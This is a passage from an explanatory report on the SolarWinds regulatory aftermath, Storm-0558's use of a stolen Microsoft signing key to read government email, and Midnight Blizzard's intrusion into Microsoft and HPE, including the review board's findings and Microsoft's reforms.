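American officials also had to explain what was wrong with the operation, since their own agencies had broken into foreign companies to collect intelligence. Senator Marco Rubio thought everything known so far pointed to an intelligence operation, and warned against calling it an attack too soon. Neuberger argued that it was more than ordinary espionage because access on such a scale could also be used for disruption. Smith objected to the method, comparing the hackers to a burglar who turns off a whole city's alarms to enter one apartment.

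Smith's objection is stronger. Although the intruders spied selectively and could switch off the back door where they did not want it, they had first installed it on thousands of networks that did not interest them, giving those organizations a reason to distrust security updates. The American rule against stealing secrets for commercial gain does not cover this kind of harm.

### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

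In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes the SEC's wide-ranging allegations about the company's security claims before the breach and its disclosures afterward.

The SEC argued that SolarWinds had warned investors about cyberattacks only as a hypothetical risk, although the company's staff knew of serious weaknesses. More unusually, it also argued that poor cybersecurity violated the requirement that public companies have internal controls over their accounting. *SEC Enforcement* (2025) singles out this second argument.

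A federal judge rejected most of the SEC's case in July 2024. He found that the accounting rules concerned financial records and did not give the SEC power over cybersecurity in general. He also dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' statements after the attack, which he thought relied on hindsight. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) notes that a narrow fraud claim survived. It concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website, published before the breach was known, that described strong passwords and strict limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that internal messages showed the company knew otherwise.

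According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, leading security chiefs at other companies to stop writing down the weaknesses they found. Mandia had told Congress in 2021 that fear of lawsuits already discouraged companies from sharing information about break-ins.

This is a good argument against punishing a company for having weaknesses, which every large company has. It is less persuasive against the claim that survived, because a company can keep a frank internal list of its problems without publicly denying them. Customers and investors cannot inspect a company's security themselves, so they depend on its public statements being true.

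The claim never went to trial. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025. On November 20 they asked the court to dismiss the case instead. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

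Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* calls the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated it would go to trial. The SEC's new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, signed the filing herself. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. The reversal more likely reflects a change of policy at the SEC than new evidence. Ramakrishna said the outcome affirmed that his team had "acted with integrity throughout", but no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

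### The cases against four customers

In October 2024 the SEC also accused four technology companies of misleading investors about intrusions by the same group. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings:

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys, an IT services company | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions and the theft of gigabytes of data |
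| Avaya, a communications company | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point, a security company | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described its cyber risks only in general terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the intruders had taken or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed |

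Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC was judging the companies with hindsight and punishing them for leaving out details that would not have mattered to investors. They also worried that companies would respond by disclosing large amounts of trivial information.

The objection has some force in Avaya's case, because the 145 files may not have been important. It is weaker for Unisys, because a company that knows about a theft should not describe theft as something that might happen. The four companies, all SolarWinds customers, agreed to pay penalties over their disclosures more than a year before the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, which paid the agency nothing.

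## How did Storm-0558 read government email with a stolen Microsoft key?

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, read American officials' email by forging login tokens with a Microsoft signing key. The key was seven years old and meant only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government mailboxes too. Microsoft has never publicly established how the group obtained the key.

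Most public information about the case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned 20 organizations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims. In April 2024 the board published its conclusion that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred".

### From a consumer key to a government mailbox

Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and for enterprise customers, such as companies and government departments. Each system had its own signing keys, and a consumer key was not supposed to work on an enterprise mailbox.

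Microsoft's enterprise system automatically replaced old signing keys, so a stolen one would eventually stop working. In the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, employees replaced keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It planned to automate the process but had not done so by 2023, and it had no alert to tell staff when a key was getting old. As a result, a key made in 2016 and due to be retired in March 2021 still worked two years later.

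To read an American diplomat's email, Storm-0558 could write a token in the diplomat's name and sign it with its copy of the 2016 key. The mail server would then receive a request for a government mailbox with a token that carried a consumer signature.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the mail server accepted the stolen key when it should have rejected it. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing a single list of valid keys for both login systems, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. A program that used the list had to check that the signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft supplied ready-made code for the first check but only described the second in its documentation. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its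 developers assumed that the ready-made code did both checks.

The mail server therefore found the 2016 key on the list, confirmed that the signature was mathematically valid, and opened the diplomat's mailbox without checking whether the key was meant for that type of account.

A second flaw made it easier for the group to keep its access. Microsoft (2023) found that the group could get a new token by presenting an earlier one to part of the webmail service. The group's programs then used these tokens to download messages and attachments.

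Together, the key and the missing check gave the group access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Storm-0558 needed only that one key, whereas the Yahoo hackers had needed a separate secret value for each account whose cookie they forged, and the SolarWinds intruders had needed each victim organization's own signing key. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that a consumer key would open enterprise mail, but thinks it may have found out by trial and error.

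### Whose email did the group read?

The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts of people associated with them. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China; and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House's Taiwan caucus. The Board counted four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions among the victims outside the United States.

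The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department first identified six compromised accounts, some of which belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that month. It later found six more, and then a thirteenth after investigators obtained a copy of a server the hackers had rented.

CISA confirmed that the hackers had not accessed classified information in the government accounts, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*. But the mailboxes probably contained a lot about American diplomatic and economic policy toward China, which would have been useful to Chinese officials just before Blinken arrived.

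Storm-0558 had relatively few victims, although it could have opened almost any mailbox. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to avoid detection. The security company Wiz pointed out in July 2023 that the key could also have opened some other applications that relied on Microsoft's login system. Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used the key only for email. However, its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before May 15, the start date Microsoft published.

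### The State Department's alarm

Exchange Online records the reading of mailboxes in a log called MailItemsAccessed, even though a forged token leaves no record of a login. In 2023 Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium license, and the State Department was one of the few victims, perhaps the only one, that had one.

The department's security staff had used the log to work out which applications normally opened its mailboxes and how they behaved, and had written rules that raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern. On June 16, 2023, one of these rules, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day, even though the rule had given false alarms before and the activity could have been innocent.

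CISA later reproduced the technique and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. Any victim with the log could in principle have caught them. But the Board heard that few organizations studied it closely, and that smaller ones would have found this difficult because the log was so large.

Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion on its own, and at first it wrongly assumed that the hackers had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices. Acting on Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft's analysts then found that the hackers' access did not match any tokens its login system had issued, and eventually that the tokens had been signed with a consumer key.

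The order of the next steps is unclear because, according to the Board's report, Microsoft disabled the key two days before discovering that the hackers were using it. By early July, Microsoft had blocked the key, fixed both flaws and replaced its other consumer signing keys.

The hackers' use of the wrong kind of key also helped Microsoft trace them. Microsoft's own systems never signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could treat every such token as a forgery. After Microsoft blocked the key, Storm-0558 began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes. This suggests that it had no other working key, although the Board considered it unresolved whether the group had obtained more.

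Other victims had trouble finding out what they had lost. Microsoft could turn on the detailed log for them but could not recover past entries it had never collected. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but logs it provided later showed the hackers had been in the department's mail since June 6.

The warnings to individuals did not work well. Some people thought Microsoft's messages were spam and ignored them. Congressman Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using its link. A new password did not protect against forged tokens, and he learned only later from the FBI that hackers had entered his account. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

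### How was the key stolen?

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft and assigned a team to each. The hypotheses ranged from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. Each team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again. Nine months after the discovery of the intrusion, the teams were still working.

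In September 2023, Microsoft published a possible explanation for how Storm-0558 got the key. According to Microsoft, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. The snapshot should have left out the signing key, but a software error caused it to be included, and Microsoft's scans missed it. Employees then moved the snapshot from the isolated signing system to an internet-connected corporate network to study the crash. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the snapshot. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft, but called this the "most probable mechanism".

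Microsoft soon realized that part of this account was wrong, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not tell the public until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would correct the post. The correction also changed other details. For example, according to the correction, Microsoft's rules had not forbidden employees from moving crash dumps out of the signing system, but employees did not necessarily do so routinely.

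Even then, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was that the key had left the secure system through "operational errors" and that the hackers had found it through the engineer's account. This was its earlier theory without the most specific claim. But the Board found that Microsoft had no evidence anyone had moved the key improperly.

But the engineer's account is a real lead. In April 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G phone technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already taken over an Affirmed engineer's computer by then. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without detecting that the computer was compromised. The hackers captured the engineer's authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network.

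Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, looking for documents about how the company managed its cloud and login systems. Microsoft suspects a connection with the 2023 intrusion because this is the only other time it knows the group entered its network. The group's interest in login systems makes the connection more plausible, but the evidence is still circumstantial, since the group could have broken in at another time without being noticed.

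The dates also complicate the theory. Microsoft's mail system did not accept consumer keys for enterprise accounts until 2022, so hackers who stole the key in 2021 could not yet have used it to read government email. They would have had to keep it for most of two years, or use it on consumer accounts without anyone noticing. Neither is implausible for a patient spy agency, but an unknown later theft would fit the evidence about as well.

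The lack of an explanation makes the theft worse for customers, because nobody can be sure that Microsoft has closed the route the thieves used. Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its September post were "not material". The Board was right to disagree, because customers who read the post would have thought that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

### The links to China, Aurora and RSA

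Microsoft assessed with "moderate confidence" that Storm-0558 was based in China, partly because the hackers worked mainly from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time, Monday to Friday. The group had also previously targeted people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

The Board went further and described the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. Its members included senior officials from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, who may have seen intelligence that Microsoft had not. The choice of victims supports this conclusion, since few besides the Chinese government would have had as much use for the email of officials preparing for talks in Beijing. The public evidence does not identify any individual hacker or the agency that employed them.

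After the 2023 intrusion became public, Google's threat researchers linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group that broke into Google in 2009 in Operation Aurora, and to the 2011 theft from RSA. The Board did not explain what the entity was, and it could be a person, a front company or a server. A hacker who worked on both operations would be strong evidence of a link, but a shared server might only mean that two groups had the same supplier.

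The hackers went after login systems or login secrets in each operation, which gives the link some support. But these are obvious targets for any capable spy agency, as the SolarWinds case showed.

Elsewhere in its report, the Board treats the link as settled and criticizes Microsoft for failing to strengthen its systems after "multiple attempts" by the same group, including Aurora and RSA. The published evidence does not support that certainty, but the criticism does not really depend on the link, because Microsoft should have learned from the earlier thefts whoever was behind them.

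### The Board's verdict on Microsoft

The Board found a "cascade" of avoidable errors. If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, or had set up alerts for old ones, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. If the mail system had checked the key's type, the hackers could have entered only consumer accounts. Microsoft might also have detected the forgeries itself if it had looked for tokens that differed from those its own systems produced.

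Other cloud providers told the Board that they had stronger protections, such as Google's database of issued tokens. Amazon's cloud customers used software that signed each request separately, and each signature authorized only that one action, unlike a token that works for whoever holds it. Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys, so a thief could not use one customer's key against the others.

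These companies compete with Microsoft, and the Board relied largely on their own descriptions of their systems, which may have had weaknesses that no attack had yet exposed. But the main facts about the old key came from Microsoft, and they are damaging even without a comparison to its competitors.

Overall, the Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It cited the engineer's compromised computer, the long delay in correcting the September post, and a Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email that the company disclosed in January 2024. It also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The Board believed the company had drifted from this principle.

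It is harder to prove a conclusion about a large company's culture than one about a key. A single neglected system could be an isolated failure, and Microsoft had stopped replacing the keys after an outage, and outages also harm customers. But it then left the old keys in use for two years, which suggests that nobody with enough authority treated the risk as urgent. Microsoft's delayed correction is also hard to explain as a technical mistake.

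The Board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines, and to consider pausing new cloud features until security had substantially improved. It also called on cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs, as Microsoft had recently done, and asked CISA to check each year which protections the major providers used and to publish the results.

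### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft had announced its main response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. SecurityWeek's *After Major Cloud Hacks, Microsoft Unveils ‘Secure Future Initiative’* reported that the initiative promised faster fixes for cloud flaws, better management of signing keys and safer default settings. In April 2024 Rob Joyce, a Board member and former NSA cybersecurity director, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

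Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) announced that the company's consumer and enterprise systems now created and stored their signing keys in special hardware and replaced them automatically. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to "confidential" virtual machines, which are designed to protect data even while a program is using it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) said these changes helped block the routes that the company suspected Storm-0558 had used.

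Microsoft does not know how the key was stolen, so it cannot show that it has closed that route. But the changes should help against many possible thefts. A key that stays inside special hardware is much less likely to end up in a crash dump, and a thief who does obtain one has less time to use it.

By November 2025, Microsoft had made progress on several of the Board's other recommendations:

| The Board's recommendation | What Microsoft reported by November 2025 |
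|---|---|
| Check tokens with the same code everywhere | Standard code checks more than 94% of enterprise tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% in April |
| Check tokens against a record of those issued | "High coverage for critical tokens", with no figure |
| Limit how many customers each key covers | Done for "many key types", with no figure |
| Keep logs for at least two years after a key expires | Two-year minimum for security logs, which six of seven major categories meet |
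| Publish all cloud flaws, even those that customers need not fix | 53 such flaws published since January 2025 |

The rule on logs is weaker than the Board's proposal, which was for providers to keep logs for as long as a key was in use and for at least two years after it expired. If hackers had stolen the 2016 key in April 2021, a plain two-year requirement would have allowed Microsoft to delete the evidence before anyone discovered the intrusion in June 2023. The difference matters less if Microsoft now replaces its keys frequently.

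Microsoft also changed how it manages security. By April 2025, it had appointed 14 deputy security chiefs for different parts of the company. It also made security part of every employee's performance review. Microsoft said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative for 11 months.

Progress on the whole program has been slower. In April 2025 Microsoft said that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) again listed five as nearly complete, and 12 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress.

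Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that the company had isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one part of its systems to another, up from about 94% in April 2025. That figure is more relevant to Storm-0558 than the report's figure for phishing-resistant login methods, which protected 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at the company. Those methods protect against stolen passwords but not forged tokens.

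All of these figures come from Microsoft, which also chose the objectives and decides when it has met them. Practical 365, a website for people who manage Microsoft's products, found it "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative was working. Storing keys in hardware and replacing them automatically are specific improvements that address known failures. The claim that the company's culture has changed is much harder for an outsider to check.

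### What happened to the Board?

The Board could have returned to these questions, but it lost all its members in January 2025. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the members of all its advisory boards in the first week of President Trump's second term. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

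The Board was then still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone companies. Greene (2025) noted in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the executive order calling for the Board was still in force that September, but that the administration had not appointed new members.

The department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, had said in February 2025 that it planned to bring the Board back "at the right time". MeriTalk later reported that the department had said nothing more about the plan. In May four senators, including Mark Warner and Ron Wyden, asked for the Board's return, arguing that the uncertainty was harming the country's cyber defenses.

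By late 2026 some members of Congress wanted to create a replacement for the Board by law. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate cyberattacks that use AI and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Two days after DiMolfetta's report, Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, lamented that without the Board the country no longer had an independent body to explain such failures.

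The Storm-0558 case is a good argument for having a review board. Companies took part in the Cyber Safety Review Board's review voluntarily, and the Board never found out how the hackers had stolen the key. But it did establish that Microsoft didn't know either, at a time when Microsoft's customers had good reason to believe it did.

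## How did Midnight Blizzard reach Microsoft's email and source code?

In late November 2023, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account. They used the account to take over an OAuth application with far-reaching permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. They then used secrets from the stolen email to enter some of Microsoft's source code repositories. Microsoft has not said publicly which code they reached.

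Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group behind the SolarWinds compromise, also took Microsoft's correspondence with US government agencies and other customers. HPE disclosed a break-in by the same group five days after Microsoft did, although the hackers had entered HPE about six months before they entered Microsoft.

### From a test account to corporate email

Microsoft (2024) found that Midnight Blizzard limited its password spraying to a small number of accounts and made few attempts, so that failed logins would not lock accounts or attract attention. The group also used residential proxies, which send traffic through internet addresses that ordinary users share. The addresses changed so often that a list of suspicious ones would have helped defenders little.

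One of the guessed passwords opened an account in a test "tenant", a separate section of Microsoft's cloud with its own users, programs and administrators. A large organization may have several tenants. The password was enough because the account did not have multifactor authentication (a second check, such as a phone code). Microsoft said that if the same team set up the tenant today, its policies would require the second check. Evidently nobody had applied those policies to the older tenant.

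An account in one tenant cannot normally open mail in another, but the hackers crossed over using an old test application that had access to both.

Suppose programmers at Maria's employer build a calendar tool in a test tenant. To try it on real calendars, an administrator adds it to the corporate tenant and allows it to read everyone's mail. The tool now has a record in each tenant, with its permissions listed in the corporate one and its password kept in the test one. A thief who controls the test tenant can add a second password, log in to the corporate tenant as the tool, and read Maria's mail. Logging in as the tool doesn't require the code from Maria's phone.

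Microsoft said that its test application had "elevated access" to the corporate environment and that the hackers had "compromised" it, but did not explain who had given the application this access or why. In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024), a researcher at the security firm SpecterOps, took "compromised" to mean that the hackers had added a credential of their own, as the thief does in the example. Robbins was working from Microsoft's description and had no inside knowledge of the case.

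The hackers next created several OAuth applications and a user account in the corporate tenant to approve them. They then used the old test application to give the new ones the "full_access_as_app" role, which lets a program open mailboxes in Exchange Online. They probably created the extra applications in case they lost the account they had started with.

Robbins argued that the hackers must have had much more power than they needed to read email. An application can hand out roles like this one only if it has one of the highest permissions in Microsoft's login system, and with that permission it can give itself almost any other. Robbins concluded that the hackers had "complete, unmitigated control" of the corporate tenant and could have read every employee's mail. Microsoft did not say this in its account. Robbins helped create a tool for finding such weaknesses, so he had a reason to stress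 them, and his guess about the exact permission may be wrong. But his main argument follows from Microsoft's description of what the old application did, so it is probably right.

Microsoft said the attack was "not the result of a vulnerability" in its products or services. This is accurate if "vulnerability" means a software flaw, since every component apparently worked as designed. The attack succeeded because Microsoft had set up its own systems in a way that let an intruder get from a weakly protected test account to senior executives' email in two steps.

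Microsoft promised in January 2024 to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business. The Stack's *Microsoft CISO Igor Tsyganskiy* later reported that Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications. Few of these can have had permissions as dangerous as the test application's, but there were so many that it would have been hard to keep track of them all.

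### What were the hackers looking for?

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Its investigators found the hackers' activity in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail, and said their knowledge of the group's habits had helped. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors dated January 19, says the company removed the hackers' access to the mailboxes on or about January 13.

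The hackers entered "a very small percentage" of corporate email accounts and copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft would not say how many accounts. If Robbins is right, the hackers could have entered more accounts but chose not to. They may have wanted to avoid notice, as Microsoft believes Storm-0558 did.

According to Microsoft, the hackers were at first looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft tracks the group, publishes its methods and warns its victims, so email from Microsoft's security staff would be very useful to the SVR. The hackers could learn which of their servers Microsoft had identified and abandon them. They could also continue more confidently with any operation that nobody at Microsoft had mentioned. The Aurora hackers may have had a similar motive if they looked up American surveillance orders.

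Microsoft did not publish the searches or explain how it had worked out the hackers' aim. By saying "initially," it also left open what they wanted afterward. The same group had searched Microsoft's source code for passwords and keys during the SolarWinds campaign, so it probably did not ignore the ones it came across in email.

The search for information about Midnight Blizzard is also a clue to who was responsible, since few other hackers would be so interested in that group. Otherwise, the public case rests mostly on Microsoft's assessment. The company has published the hackers' methods, including the abuse of OAuth applications, which Midnight Blizzard had used against other victims. Methods alone are weak evidence, but CISA also blamed Midnight Blizzard and called it a Russian state-sponsored actor. Microsoft (2024) named the SVR in written testimony to Congress in June 2024. The attribution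 is probably correct, although outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

### From stolen email to source code

On March 8, 2024, Microsoft told investors in an amended notice that the hackers had been using information from the stolen email to enter, or try to enter, other parts of the company. They had reached some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not describe a particular break-in, but if an engineer had emailed a colleague the password for a repository, for example, the hackers could have tried to log in with it.

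The March statement was considerably worse than the one in January:

| | January 19, 2024 | March 8, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | Access to some repositories |
| Company systems | No evidence of access to production systems | Access to some internal systems |
| Customers | No evidence of access to customer environments | No evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" |
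| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |

Because the line about AI systems is missing, Microsoft's denial on this point still dates from one week into its investigation. The omission is not evidence that the hackers reached those systems, since the company may simply have shortened its list.

The hackers also went back to guessing passwords. Microsoft reported that in February they increased the volume of some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, by as much as tenfold from January's already large level. It did not say whether any of the new guesses worked.

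Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*, reported that a company spokesman would not describe the source code Midnight Blizzard had accessed or say what the hackers could now do with it. Microsoft also did not say whether they had copied any of it. In 2021, by contrast, it named the products whose code the same group had partly downloaded. Microsoft would have had good reason to say so if the hackers had opened only a few unimportant files, but it may have kept quiet because the investigation was still going on.

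Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security firm Tenable, accused Microsoft of "misleading statements". The January notice was not clearly misleading. Microsoft said in it only that there was no evidence "to date", and said in the March update that evidence of further break-ins had appeared "in recent weeks", so both statements could have been accurate at the time. The January notice was still too reassuring, because Microsoft already knew that a skilled intelligence service had copied its staff's email, and corporate email often contains passwords.

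Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had broken into the services it runs for customers. That finding can be true even though some customers later discovered that the hackers had used stolen secrets against them. A hacker who finds a customer's password in an email and logs in to that customer's account has not broken into the service, which would treat the login as genuine.

### When did Microsoft get the hackers out?

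Microsoft has given a date for the end of the hackers' access only for the mailboxes. It said in March that "further unauthorized access may occur", and Bajak reported that the company was still trying to evict the hackers. Microsoft does not appear to have announced since then that they were gone. After the March update, it continued to warn investors that the group could use what it had taken to try to get in again.

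The dwell time was therefore about seven weeks for the email accounts, but nobody outside Microsoft can calculate it for the repositories and internal systems. Even with a firm date, customers could still have been at risk, because closing every account the hackers had used would not delete the copies of email they had taken. Any passwords and keys in those copies could still work until their owners replaced them.

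### The emergency directive to federal agencies

Some of the stolen email was correspondence between Microsoft and US government agencies. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive CISA issued in April 2024, called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" to those agencies. CISA's emergency directives are binding on civilian agencies. This one did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or classified "national security systems", so it does not show whether the hackers took their correspondence too.

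Microsoft and CISA had notified every agency whose email they knew the hackers had copied. If an agency's stolen email contained passwords or other login secrets, Microsoft promised to send the agency the metadata, which is information about a message such as its sender and date. The agency then had to do the following:

- replace the exposed secrets immediately
- reset the logins of the programs concerned by April 30, and switch off any programs it no longer needed
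- check the activity logs of the affected accounts for signs of an intruder by the same date

All the affected agencies, including those with no known exposed secrets, had to find the full text of their stolen correspondence and assess the possible damage by April 30. This was sensible because intruders can use emails that contain no passwords. For instance, they could use a support request that describes an agency's network to work out where to attack it.

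CISA (2024) published the directive on April 11 and warned that organizations outside the federal government might also be affected. Agencies had received it earlier, since their first reports were due on April 8. The delay presumably gave them time to change their passwords before the hackers could read about the order.

CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine other emergency directives. Most of the ten concerned specific software flaws that another CISA program now covered. The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog* reported that CISA considered the objectives of the rest achieved and their requirements out of date. The decision suggests that agencies had replaced the exposed secrets, but it does not show what the hackers had learned from the correspondence.

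### What happened to Microsoft's other customers?

The clearest example of the hackers using a stolen secret involves the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reported that they found a set of the department's credentials in the stolen email and used them around January 2024 to log in to a test environment in its Microsoft cloud account. They stayed for one second, and officials thought they were probably checking whether the credentials worked.

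The credentials worked, and the department did not change them until Microsoft notified it in March, so the hackers could apparently have returned at any time in those two months. The department found that the hackers had taken no other credentials or sensitive email, but it was still investigating in July. The group had therefore started trying customers' secrets at about the time Microsoft discovered the breach, well before the company warned the public in March that this was happening.

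Other notices followed over several months. The US Agency for Global Media, which provides news to countries that restrict the press, learned that the hackers might have stolen some of its data, but said no security data or sensitive personal information was involved. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, said it had fixed the weakness after Microsoft contacted it. Bloomberg had already reported that the breach exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. Microsoft would not identify the affected customers, so the only ones publicly known are those that came forward or that journalists found.

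In late June 2024, more than five months after the first announcement, some customers were only then learning that the hackers had read their correspondence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported that Microsoft had built a secure website where customers could review the stolen messages. The emailed notice included a link for choosing who would review them, and some recipients asked on Reddit whether it was a phishing attempt. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a phisher would also send an unexpected breach warning with a link. Congressman Bacon had distrusted a warning about Storm-0558 for much the same reason a year earlier.

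The British government was also affected. According to The Record's *Russian spies hacked UK government data and emails earlier this year*, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reported the incident to the data protection regulator on May 2, 2024. An official description of that report, which The Record obtained, mentions a "nation state attack" on a supplier and links it to Microsoft's January announcement. A government spokesperson said there was no evidence that the hackers had entered the Home Office's own systems, and the stolen data appears to have been correspondence that Microsoft held.

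British law requires an organization to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it. The Home Office either missed this deadline or, more likely, did not find out about the breach until more than three months after Microsoft's announcement. The regulator decided to take no further action.

Some of the delay was unavoidable because Microsoft had to work out which messages the hackers had copied, find the secrets in them, and identify the customers concerned. But stolen passwords are most useful to hackers before the customers know about the theft. Microsoft could have advised all its customers in January to replace any secrets they had ever emailed to its staff. Most of those replacements would have been unnecessary, but the Department of Veterans Affairs might have changed its credentials two months sooner.

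### The breach of Hewlett Packard Enterprise

HPE disclosed its own intrusion on January 24, 2024, in a notice to investors reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). On December 12, 2023, HPE was told that hackers, believed to be Midnight Blizzard, were in its cloud email. It found that they had been copying data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May 2023. Some of these belonged to cybersecurity staff, as at Microsoft, and others to people in sales and marketing and in various business divisions.

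HPE had already learned in June 2023 that, as early as May, the group had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. HPE investigated with outside experts, took steps to remove the hackers, and judged that the theft had not materially affected the company. It later concluded that the email intrusion was probably related. HPE must have missed the mailbox access in its June investigation, and the hackers may have kept that access for another six months. HPE's predecessor had similar trouble removing Chinese intruders.

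News reports often paired the Microsoft and HPE breaches, which have a good deal in common. CRN's *HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack* quoted HPE as saying that the affected email system was Microsoft's Office 365. HPE's notice does not explain how the hackers got in. They could not have used secrets from Microsoft's stolen email to first enter HPE, because they were reading HPE's mail about six months before they got into Microsoft's test account. The use of Office 365 does not show that Microsoft's service was at fault, since a stolen employee password would also have opened a mailbox.

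It is also unclear who warned HPE. HPE's notice dates the warning to December 12, a month before Microsoft discovered its own intrusion. This contradicts Bajak, who wrote that HPE had heard about the breach two weeks before disclosing it, at about the time of Microsoft's discovery. Bajak's timing would suggest that Microsoft's investigation had uncovered both breaches. Microsoft did find that Midnight Blizzard was targeting other organizations and began to notify them, but HPE already knew by then.

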